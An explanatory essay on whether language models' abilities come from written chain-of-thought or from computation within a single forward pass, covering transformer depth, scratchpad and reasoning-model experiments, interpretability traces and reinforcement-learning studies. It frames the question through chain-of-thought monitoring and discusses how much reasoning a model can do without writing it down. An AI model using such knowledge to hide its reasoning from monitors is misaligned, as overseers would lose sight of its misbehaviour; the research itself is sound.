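# Whether Language Models Owe Their Abilities to Step-by-Step Reasoning or to Single-Pass Parallel Computation

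## How a transformer computes an answer, and what written reasoning adds

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Nearly all the leading models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer can answer a question immediately, or it can first write out intermediate steps, which then become part of the text it works from. Models solve many more problems when they write out the steps. Researchers disagree about how much of the models' ability comes from those steps and how much comes from computation inside the network that nobody reads. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can inspect a model's written steps for signs of misbehaviour, but that this check weakens if the model can do the relevant reasoning without writing it down.

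### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model described in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, which in this model is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of 48 layers, and each layer replaces every vector with a new one.

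A layer has two parts. For each position in the text, the attention part calculates how relevant every earlier position is and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to their relevance. The feedforward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention is the only operation that connects one token with another, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks a token.

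This whole run, from input text to a prediction of the next token, is called a forward pass. The new token is added to the end of the text, and another forward pass produces the token after it.

### Across and up

Computation in a transformer runs along two axes, which Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call horizontal and vertical. The horizontal axis runs across the positions in the text and the vertical axis runs up through the layers. Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, write the rule for an ordinary transformer roughly as follows, where $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$:

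$$h_\ell^{(i)} = \mathrm{Layer}_\ell\left(h_{\ell-1}^{(i)};\; h_{\ell-1}^{(0)}, \ldots, h_{\ell-1}^{(i-1)}\right)$$

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the layer below, so no position at layer 5 depends on another position at that layer. Given a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the hardware can compute all 1,000 vectors for layer 5 at the same time. Layer 6 still needs the results of layer 5, so the computation is parallel across positions but serial across layers, meaning that each layer needs the result of the one before.

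Each time information moves from one token position to another, it also moves up a layer, so no path through a network of $L$ layers can have more than $L$ such moves. A longer prompt makes the computation wider but not deeper. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a three-layer network.

Developers chose this design because it speeds up training. The whole text is available during training, so the network can predict every word in it at once, and developers can spread the work over many processors. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* notes that this advantage disappears after training, when the model has to produce its output one token at a time.

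Layers are a rough unit of serial computation, since each contains several operations. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a finer measure. Using a closely related measure, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that the depth of open-weight models mostly tracks their layer count and has grown slowly in recent years. Models have become much larger over the same period, mostly by becoming wider.

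### Why a late result cannot go back to an early layer

If layer 30 computes a result that layer 3 could have used, layer 3 cannot use it in the same forward pass because it has already run. At the next position in the text, layer 3 does not receive the result from layer 30 either, because it takes input only from layer 2.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes an error by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user told the model that Fred had taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank. When the user asked about footwear, the model advised against sandals at a river bank. When the user then asked whether Fred would find an ATM at this bank, the model answered that it was highly likely. The paper connects the error to a finding by Lepori and colleagues (2025) in a smaller model, whose vectors for "bank" were ambiguous in the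 shallow layers and represented the river meaning only in deeper ones. When the model processed later words, its shallow layers had no access to the meaning resolved in the deeper layers. Newer models make this particular mistake much less often.

Two-hop questions have the same difficulty. To say what year Obama's wife was born, a network has to identify Michelle Obama and then retrieve her date of birth. If the layers that hold the date come before the layers that identify her, the network identifies her too late to retrieve the date in the same pass. Tang and Lu cite an experiment in which Biran and colleagues (2024) copied a vector from a higher layer back into a lower one and ran the network again. This corrected some of the failures, which is fairly direct evidence that the model had the missing fact, but in too high a layer to use it.

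To avoid recomputing earlier positions at every step, the software that runs a transformer stores two vectors per position per layer, called keys and values, in a cache that later positions read through attention. But each entry stays at the layer where the network made it, so the output of layer 30 at an earlier position is available to layers 31 and above at later positions, but never to layers 1 to 30. Wang and colleagues call such stored results "depth-frozen". The output of the top layer does not enter the cache.

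Information can therefore return to layer 1 only through the chosen token. Once the software has picked a token, that token enters layer 1 of the next pass and goes through all the layers. One choice among 196,608 tokens carries at most log₂(196,608), or about 17.6 bits, while the vector it replaces holds 4,096 numbers. A model can write more tokens to carry more information, or it can rebuild what it needs from the cache.

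Some newer designs work differently. The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues feeds the top vector back in alongside the token. Looped transformers add depth by running the same layers several times for each token, though *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that they ordinarily pass nothing extra from one position to the next. The discussion below covers ordinary transformers.

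### A sum with three steps

Consider a 48-layer model that has to compute 47 + 38 + 26 + 51, where each number is a single token. Working from left to right takes three additions, which give 85, then 111, then 162. Each addition after the first needs the previous total.

If the model has to answer at once, it gets one forward pass. Within 48 layers it must recognise the task, bring the four numbers together and add them to get 162. If it writes the running totals, it gets three passes. The first pass outputs 85, which is fed back into the first layer. The second pass adds 26 to get 111, and the third adds 51 to get 162. Writing out full equations ("47 + 38 = 85, 85 + 26 = 111, 111 + 51 = 162") takes 17 tokens if each number and symbol counts as one.

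| What the model writes | Forward passes | Longest serial path, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 1 | 48 |
| The three running totals | 3 | 144 |
| The full equations | 17 | 816 |

In general, $T$ written tokens allow a serial path of at most about $T \times L$ layers, but many of the 17 passes in the last row only copy a number or place a plus sign.

A model can do a sum this small without written reasoning. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, sums of three numbers between 0 and 100 and required it to answer immediately. It was right 99.4% of the time. They then disabled parts of the network to find out how little of it the model needed. The model could still do the sums when almost the first half of its layers moved no information about the particular numbers between positions. Two middle layers were enough to bring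 the numbers to the last position, where the remaining layers finished the calculation. They found no sign that the model added the first two numbers at the position of the second and added the third later.

Intermediate results can still appear in the middle layers during a single pass. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) gave a smaller Llama model expressions such as 2 + 3 × 3. They applied the logit lens, which converts the vector at a middle layer into the token the model would predict if it stopped there. The intermediate result (9 in this example) was the top prediction somewhere between layers 16 and 27 in 63.6% of the 4,401 expressions that the model answered correctly. So a single pass can apparently do short serial calculations across successive layers. In the other 36%, the model may have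 represented the intermediate result in a form that the logit lens doesn't detect, or may have reached the answer without it.

Some calculations need more computation than a model can do without written reasoning. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports tests in which models with and without written reasoning both did excellently at addition, but those without it did very poorly at multiplication and division. The models that did better wrote between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

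### Chain of thought and reasoning models

A model's chain of thought (CoT) is the text it writes before its answer and reads back as input. In 2022 a team at Google showed that asking models for step-by-step solutions let them solve problems that had seemed too hard for them, and the technique spread quickly. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) attributes the gain, on theoretical grounds, to the serial computation that the steps make possible.

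At first, users asked for a chain of thought in the prompt. Developers now train models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before answering. They do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good final answers. In the simplest version of this training, as Korbak and colleagues describe it, nobody grades the chain itself. Training shapes the chain only through its contribution to the answer, much as training shapes the vectors inside the network.

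### Two distinctions that are easy to merge

Whether a computation is serial or parallel is a separate question from whether it follows a general procedure or relies on pattern-matching. The first question concerns the order in which operations can happen. The second concerns whether the model uses a method that also works on unfamiliar cases, or lacks one and answers by learned association with familiar cases. Equating written steps with real reasoning, and the single pass with a quick guess from memory, confuses the two questions.

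A parallel computation can be a sound algorithm. In the sum above, some parts of a layer could work out 47 + 38 while others work out 26 + 51, and a later layer could add 85 to 77. This takes two stages, while adding from left to right takes three, and the saving grows with the length of the sum. Adding 64 numbers one after another takes 63 stages, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes six. The same method can determine whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s, a problem called parity. Any parallel algorithm can run serially, as *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* observes, but some serial algorithms have no useful parallel form.

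Training may not find the sound method. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that a number of layers proportional to log $n$ is enough to solve a family of problems on strings of length $n$, including parity, but they stress that the proof shows what someone could construct, not what a network will learn. When Tang and Lu trained Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open model, to judge parity directly on strings of up to 70 digits, it got 53.78% right, barely better than chance.

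The evidence on what models learn for arithmetic in a single pass looks mixed. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, traced addition through the layers of a Llama model and found an orderly progression from the structure of the formula to the digits of the result, which Yan takes as a sign of computation rather than memorization. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), cited by Mamidanna and colleagues, concluded instead that models rely on many rules of thumb, each of which works for a limited range of inputs. Llama-3-8B's scores seem to fit the rules-of-thumb account better. It correctly answered 93.2% of problems of the form A + B − C but only 29.6% of the form A − B + C, a gap that would be odd in a system with a general method for adding and subtracting. Both accounts may be partly true, since a network could compute in stages and use narrow rules at each stage.

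A model can also seem to work through serial steps when it is matching patterns. In *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer MBaert describes giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra long chains of small calculations to solve without written reasoning. On some long but simple chains, the model seemed to predict the final value from statistical regularities without doing every step. When MBaert switched to operations that leave fewer such regularities, every model tested scored lower, though Astra kept a large lead.

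A written chain of thought can be an imitation of reasoning. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) points out that training normally gives a model text that records someone carrying out a procedure, not the procedure itself, and that a model can learn to produce such text without learning the procedure. The written steps may still help, because the next pass can use a correct intermediate result however the model produced it. They may also have no effect, if the first pass had already determined the answer they lead to.

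We therefore can't tell much about how a model reached an answer just from whether it wrote out its steps. We also need to know how many serial steps a sound method for the task requires, and whether a single forward pass can perform that many. If the model did write a chain of thought, we need to know whether its answer depends on what the chain contains, or whether it would have reached the same answer anyway, by a parallel method or by association with similar cases in its training data.

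## The case that written steps do the work

Some researchers hold that models solve hard problems mainly through their written reasoning. They point to problems whose steps depend on one another. A harder problem may have more such steps, but the network's number of layers stays the same. Beyond some level of difficulty, they argue, the model therefore has to write down its intermediate results.

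In an early version of this argument, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Show Your Work* that models did badly at long calculations partly because a model that answers in one forward pass "cannot adapt the amount of compute spent on a problem to its difficulty". *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* says written steps provide serial computation that is "otherwise lacking in transformers, especially when depth is low".

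### The early experiments

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, October 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems that take between two and eight steps. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solver has to work out that she bakes 8 dozen, that this makes 96 cookies, and that each person gets 6.

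The team trained a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters on problems with worked solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained it to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2%. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, attributes this drop entirely to the missing steps. But the models that wrote solutions also had a calculator, which filled in the result of any calculation they marked in the text. A model that writes only the final answer presumably gets no such help with the intermediate results, so part of the drop may come from losing the calculator.

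Nye and colleagues called written intermediate steps a scratchpad. For a sum such as 29 + 57, their training examples showed the addition column by column, with each carry. They trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on sums of nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with one did better the larger they were.

They also had a model with 137 billion parameters predict the output of Python programs, either directly or after writing a trace that listed each executed line and the values of the variables after it. With only about 1,100 training examples, the model got 5.1% of the tasks right when it wrote the trace and 10.3% when it predicted directly. After the team added 17,000 more programs to the training data, tracing reached 17.3% and direct prediction fell to 5.1%. So the model had to learn to write the steps correctly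 before they helped.

Worked steps also give a model more information during training, which could explain the advantage by itself. To check this for addition, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned to use a scratchpad and retrained them to answer directly. These models did not do significantly better than models that had never had scratchpad training. The benefit therefore seems to depend on writing the steps when answering.

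A few weeks later, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models could do this without extra training. Putting eight worked examples before each question raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%. PaLM had no calculator, and adding one raised its score only to 58.6%. Written steps can therefore make a large difference without a calculator, though the calculator probably mattered more to the much smaller model that Cobbe and colleagues tested.

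Written steps helped most on problems that needed several operations. They raised GPT-3's score from 15.6% to 46.9% on GSM8K, a set of multi-step math word problems, but lowered it from 90.9% to 88.8% on problems that needed a single operation. Wei and colleagues also asked models to join the last letters of the words in a name. The examples in the prompt all used two-word names. On names of three and four words, PaLM failed without written steps and did better with them.

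Written steps did not help small models. The 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored 4.9% on GSM8K without them and 4.1% with them. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought. A chain of thought can only break a problem into smaller pieces, and the model must still get each piece right in the forward passes that produce it.

### Reasoning models and longer chains

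OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which made reasoning models popular. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult exam for American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% and o1 solved 74%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 gained 33 points over GPT-4o in physics but only 8 in biology, as one would expect if long chains mostly help with calculation and derivation. But o1 was also trained differently from GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing more.

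OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose smoothly as the model used more computation to answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the chart plots computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computation.

Models can learn to write such chains without being shown how. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes how DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. The model learned to write intermediate explanations, backtrack and correct itself. Since training on answers alone led the model to write out its working, the working probably helps it get the answers right.

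Users of many models can now choose how much reasoning the model writes. In one method that Raschka describes, the developer gives the model an effort level during training and penalizes each token more heavily when the level is low. Because the weights are the same at every setting, comparing settings is a better test of the effect of longer reasoning than comparing two different models.

*CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, includes such a comparison on 200 questions, each of which asks for a sequence of six events. These are the results on the first attempt:

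| Model | Effort | Mean reasoning tokens | Sequences fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 472 | 59.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 1,218 | 67.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | High | 3,287 | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 1,786 | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium | 5,280 | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 5,773 | 6.0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about seven times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, and got 27 more sequences right. Each increase in effort multiplied its tokens by a little over 2.5 and raised its score by 6 or 7.5 points, much like the curve for o1. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from low to medium effort, then did much worse at high effort. It wrote only 9% more at high effort than at medium, so the extra length probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

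Higher effort doesn't reliably help on every kind of task. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark in which models operate a computer, going from low to high effort significantly improved five of ten models, made no significant difference to four and harmed one, Gemini 3.5 Flash. That model got stuck in loops until it ran out of its 20 permitted steps.

Gains also shrink near the highest reasoning settings. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, report that raising GPT-5.5 from "high" to "xhigh" added 0.3 points on a test of graduate-level science and 1.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many subjects. Dubach, in *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an index of several benchmarks rose from 51 at the lowest of five settings to 61 at the highest, while the estimated cost per task rose from $0.18 to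 $0.95.

Models write more when a problem is harder, so simply comparing long chains with short ones would be misleading. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a study using puzzles, found that longer chains were associated with lower accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% on the easiest puzzles to 5.7% on the hardest, even though models wrote several times as much on the hard ones.

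Models can also reason in writing at their lowest effort setting. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with a "Non-think" mode, but the standard prompt for its maths tests asked for step-by-step reasoning. A model in that mode can still write its working in the answer. Comparisons between modes therefore tend to show what more written reasoning adds, and they can understate what a model would lose without any.

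### The serial scaling hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to machine learning in general. They argue that for many important problems "increasing parallel computation alone is insufficient", and that further progress requires more serial computation.

Sudoku illustrates the difference between parallel and serial computation. A solver can fill in many of the blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. Solving many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as solving one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

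Their formal definition uses circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. They call a problem parallel if circuits can solve it with a gate count that grows no faster than a power of the input size $n$ and a depth that grows no faster than a power of $\log n$. They call every other problem inherently serial. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that some problems solvable in reasonable time are inherently serial.

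Liu and colleagues argue that several kinds of problem belong to this group. One is predicting a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update together according to a fixed rule. An automaton called Rule 110 has a rule with only eight cases, yet it can carry out any computation that a computer can. In general, the only known way to find its state after many updates is to go through them in order. Predicting the motion of colliding objects is similar, because billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls could in principle work as a computer.

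They also prove that in some specially constructed decision problems, choosing even a nearly optimal action requires serial computation. They argue that school maths problems are serial too, because the solver calculates each quantity from earlier ones, much as one evaluates a circuit gate by gate. Circuit evaluation is a standard example of a problem thought to be inherently serial.

If this is right, it may also explain what models can do without writing out steps. Liu and colleagues propose that models learn both quick heuristics and slower, more general algorithms during training, and fall back on the heuristics when they have too little serial computation. This may often be true, but it doesn't follow from the theory, because a parallel method, such as adding numbers in pairs, can be fully general.

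Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and that a parallel method may handle most cases that come up in practice or give an approximate answer that is good enough.

The theory is also hard to apply to GSM8K, because it describes how the required depth grows as problems get larger, and GSM8K problems take at most eight steps. Large models have dozens of layers, but a single arithmetic operation may take several of them, so depth could still limit performance on the longer problems. The theory doesn't show, however, that eight steps are too many for one pass. A model may instead fail on such a problem because it didn't learn during training to carry out the steps in the right order across its layers.

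The most relevant evidence in the paper compares writing one long chain with writing several shorter ones and taking the most common answer, using the same total number of tokens. Liu and colleagues cite Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), who found that longer chains consistently did better on four sets of maths problems. Since the total was the same, the advantage must come from how the model used the tokens. Serial depth may be only part of the reason, because a long chain also lets the model notice a mistake and try another approach, while a vote can only choose among answers already produced.

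Better ways of choosing among separate attempts can also raise scores substantially. OpenAI raised o1's score on the AIME from 74% to 83% by taking a vote among 64 attempts, and to 93% by using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000. Each attempt contained its own chain of thought, so the gains are evidence that parallel attempts can add to long serial reasoning, but not that one can replace the other.

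### Whether the serial order causes the gain

The main weakness of the case is that written steps may help a model for reasons unrelated to their serial order. Writing them gives the model more forward passes and may help it recall relevant facts or make sense of a complicated question. Nye and colleagues suggested that writing a definite number at each step may also stop small errors from building up inside the network.

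Wei and colleagues tried to rule out some of these explanations. In one test, the model wrote dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed. Its accuracy was about the same as with no steps, so extra forward passes did not seem to be enough in those models. In another test, the model gave its answer before its reasoning. Accuracy again did not improve, so the reasoning had to come before the answer to help. This result is consistent with the model using the text either to carry out a serial calculation or to understand the question.

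A third test suggests that written steps helped partly by letting the model work out what the question meant. When the model wrote only an equation before its answer, it gained little on GSM8K. One problem said that Mike scored 4 points in the first half of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the second, and asked for his total. Google's LaMDA model wrote the equation 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6, though the expression equals 9, the correct total. When it worked through the question in sentences, it calculated 5 points for the second half and a total of 9. The arithmetic is short, and at least part of the model's difficulty was turning the words into the right calculation.

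*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* tests serial computation more directly. It reports experiments in which small transformers were trained on three tasks thought to be inherently serial, such as applying a long series of reorderings to a list. The networks needed only a few layers when they used written steps, but needed a great many or failed altogether when they didn't. For parity, which has a good parallel method, a single layer was enough without written steps. This is good evidence that written steps can supply missing serial depth, but it comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks, so it doesn't show how much of PaLM's gain on word problems, or o1's on the AIME, has the same cause.

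Written steps also help on tasks that need little serial depth. Nye and colleagues asked models to evaluate polynomials such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at a given value of x. In the scratchpad, the models wrote the value of each term and then the total. No term depends on the value of another, so a network could calculate them all at once and then add them. Yet writing them out raised the 137-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1%. Long addition doesn't strictly require a long series of steps either, since computer chips routinely compute many of the carries in parallel.

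## The case that most ability lies in the single pass

Other researchers hold that a model has most of its abilities before it writes anything, and that written steps mainly help it use them. They point to multi-step calculations that researchers have traced inside single forward passes. They also argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at using what it had already learned, and that written reasoning often imitates familiar examples and fails on unfamiliar ones.

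These arguments don't all support the same conclusion. A model might learn everything it knows before reinforcement learning and still need written steps to apply it. And even if its written reasoning is imitation, the forward pass may not contain anything better.

### Several steps within one pass

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, arrived at particular answers. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each usually takes part in many unrelated calculations, so the team trained a substitute for the model's feedforward parts. It contains 30 million "features", few of which are active at once, and many of them correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. For each prompt, the team graphed how the active features influenced one another and the answer. They then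 suppressed or added features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although it also used a shortcut straight to the answer.

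This is a short serial calculation, like the question about Obama's wife, and here the model evidently identified Texas in a layer early enough to retrieve the capital.

The model's method for addition was parallel. To add 36 and 59, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another group worked out the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither group needed the other's result, and together they gave 95. (When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.)

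The feature for that last-digit rule was also active in text that contained no explicit sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the publication year, 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus the volume number. When the team replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore seems to have a reusable piece of arithmetic, not just associations with particular sums. This fits the suggestion that a network can calculate in stages, using narrow rules at each stage.

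Some internal procedures also work across languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They then replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, so such general procedures may become more common as models grow.

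The team also found that the model planned rhymes in advance. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, but suppressing them at other positions had no effect. In 25 randomly chosen poems, the team added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. The model needed many forward passes to write each line, but its plan did not appear in the text, so later passes must have read it from the cache of earlier results.

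The method explains only some of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. They found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined. The substitute network reproduces the original imperfectly. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so the graph for the antonym example leaves out an important step that worked by changing where the model attended. The changes in the original model's output are better evidence than the graphs, but they show only that the model sometimes works in this way, not how often.

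All of these findings are compatible with the view that models owe most of their ability to written steps. A network with dozens of layers has room for a few dependent steps, and the chains the team traced have only two or three. But the findings do refute the idea that a single pass can only retrieve stored answers. To find out how long the chains can get, researchers have to test models that must answer without writing anything first.

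### Pass@k and what reinforcement learning adds

Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a reasoning model by reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers. If RL only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, the reasoning model owes its ability mainly to its earlier training.

To find out what a model can produce at all, researchers let it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is $p$, then

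$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 92% chance in 256.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second.

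| | Chance on problem 1 | Chance on problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | Almost 100% |
| After RL | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning (RL). They tested several families of open models on problems in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

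With enough attempts, a model may guess a maths answer correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had written at least one valid chain for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of its 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where a model can hardly pass every test by guessing.

Yue and colleagues also checked how likely the base model was to write the RL-trained model's chains of thought. Those chains had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of its own most likely responses, though this check used only two problems. Unlike RL, distillation, in which a model learns from chains written by a stronger model, raised pass@k at every number of attempts. They conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning but that current RL methods don't.

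If the ability is already present, a better way of choosing the base model's responses should bring it out without any training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes an algorithm that favours whole responses that the base model gives a high probability. It aims to sample each response in proportion to $p_{\text{base}}^{\alpha}$, so with $\alpha = 4$ a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The paper reports that this matched RL on single attempts and sometimes did better. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained a model to match that distribution more closely and got inconsistent gains. They conclude that the algorithm works simply by finding responses that are already likely under the base model.

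A later test found a larger gap between sampling and RL. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the sampling algorithm raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 76.0% to 78.5%, while the RL-trained version scored 89.3%. The base model reached 87.7% when it used the RL-trained model's choice of token at a small fraction of positions. So RL may change only a few decisions in each response, but those decisions have a large effect on the score, and favouring likely responses doesn't reproduce them.

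### Whether reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model

Critics have questioned whether pass@k measures reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if both its chain of thought and its answer are correct. The paper found that a 32-billion-parameter base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, which inflated its pass@k, while the RL-trained version reasoned correctly much more consistently. This conflicts with what Yue and colleagues found when they read the chains themselves, but they read only a small number. The newer paper relied mainly on another language model to judge the chains, so neither check is conclusive.

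Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. Some researchers, such as the ProRL team, argue that it would. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes their claim that RL can lead a model to new solutions when the model is given new kinds of task and enough training time.

Longer training on the same problems doesn't seem to be enough. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on two sets of difficult maths problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, the average share of problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

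They argue that standard training makes this decline likely. A model typically makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance per attempt is probably around one in eight, so it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it still narrows the range of solutions the model tries. A fall in overall pass@256 could therefore hide gains on other problems. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times did become solvable during training, though a larger number became unsolvable.

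They then designed a training method that concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. These are the results on the 2025 AIME:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| After standard RL (the GRPO algorithm) | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| After RL focused on rarely solved problems | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The exam has 30 problems, so the new method solved 19 and the base model 16. On the other three tests, the new method's pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's. The base model may also have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems with more attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing all 256.

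Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. (This is a different Yue.) They trained small models on artificial maths problems that needed between two and ten operations, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. An attempt counted only if every step was correct. On problems within that range, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on harder ones with up to 20. RL on problems that were much too hard didn't consistently help in this way. RL helped with problems set in a new context only if the original training data included some examples of that context, though 1% of the data was enough.

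New abilities may be impossible to separate from better use of old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete about one chain in 27,000, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will complete 36% of chains. The model can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach before, without having learned any new kind of step.

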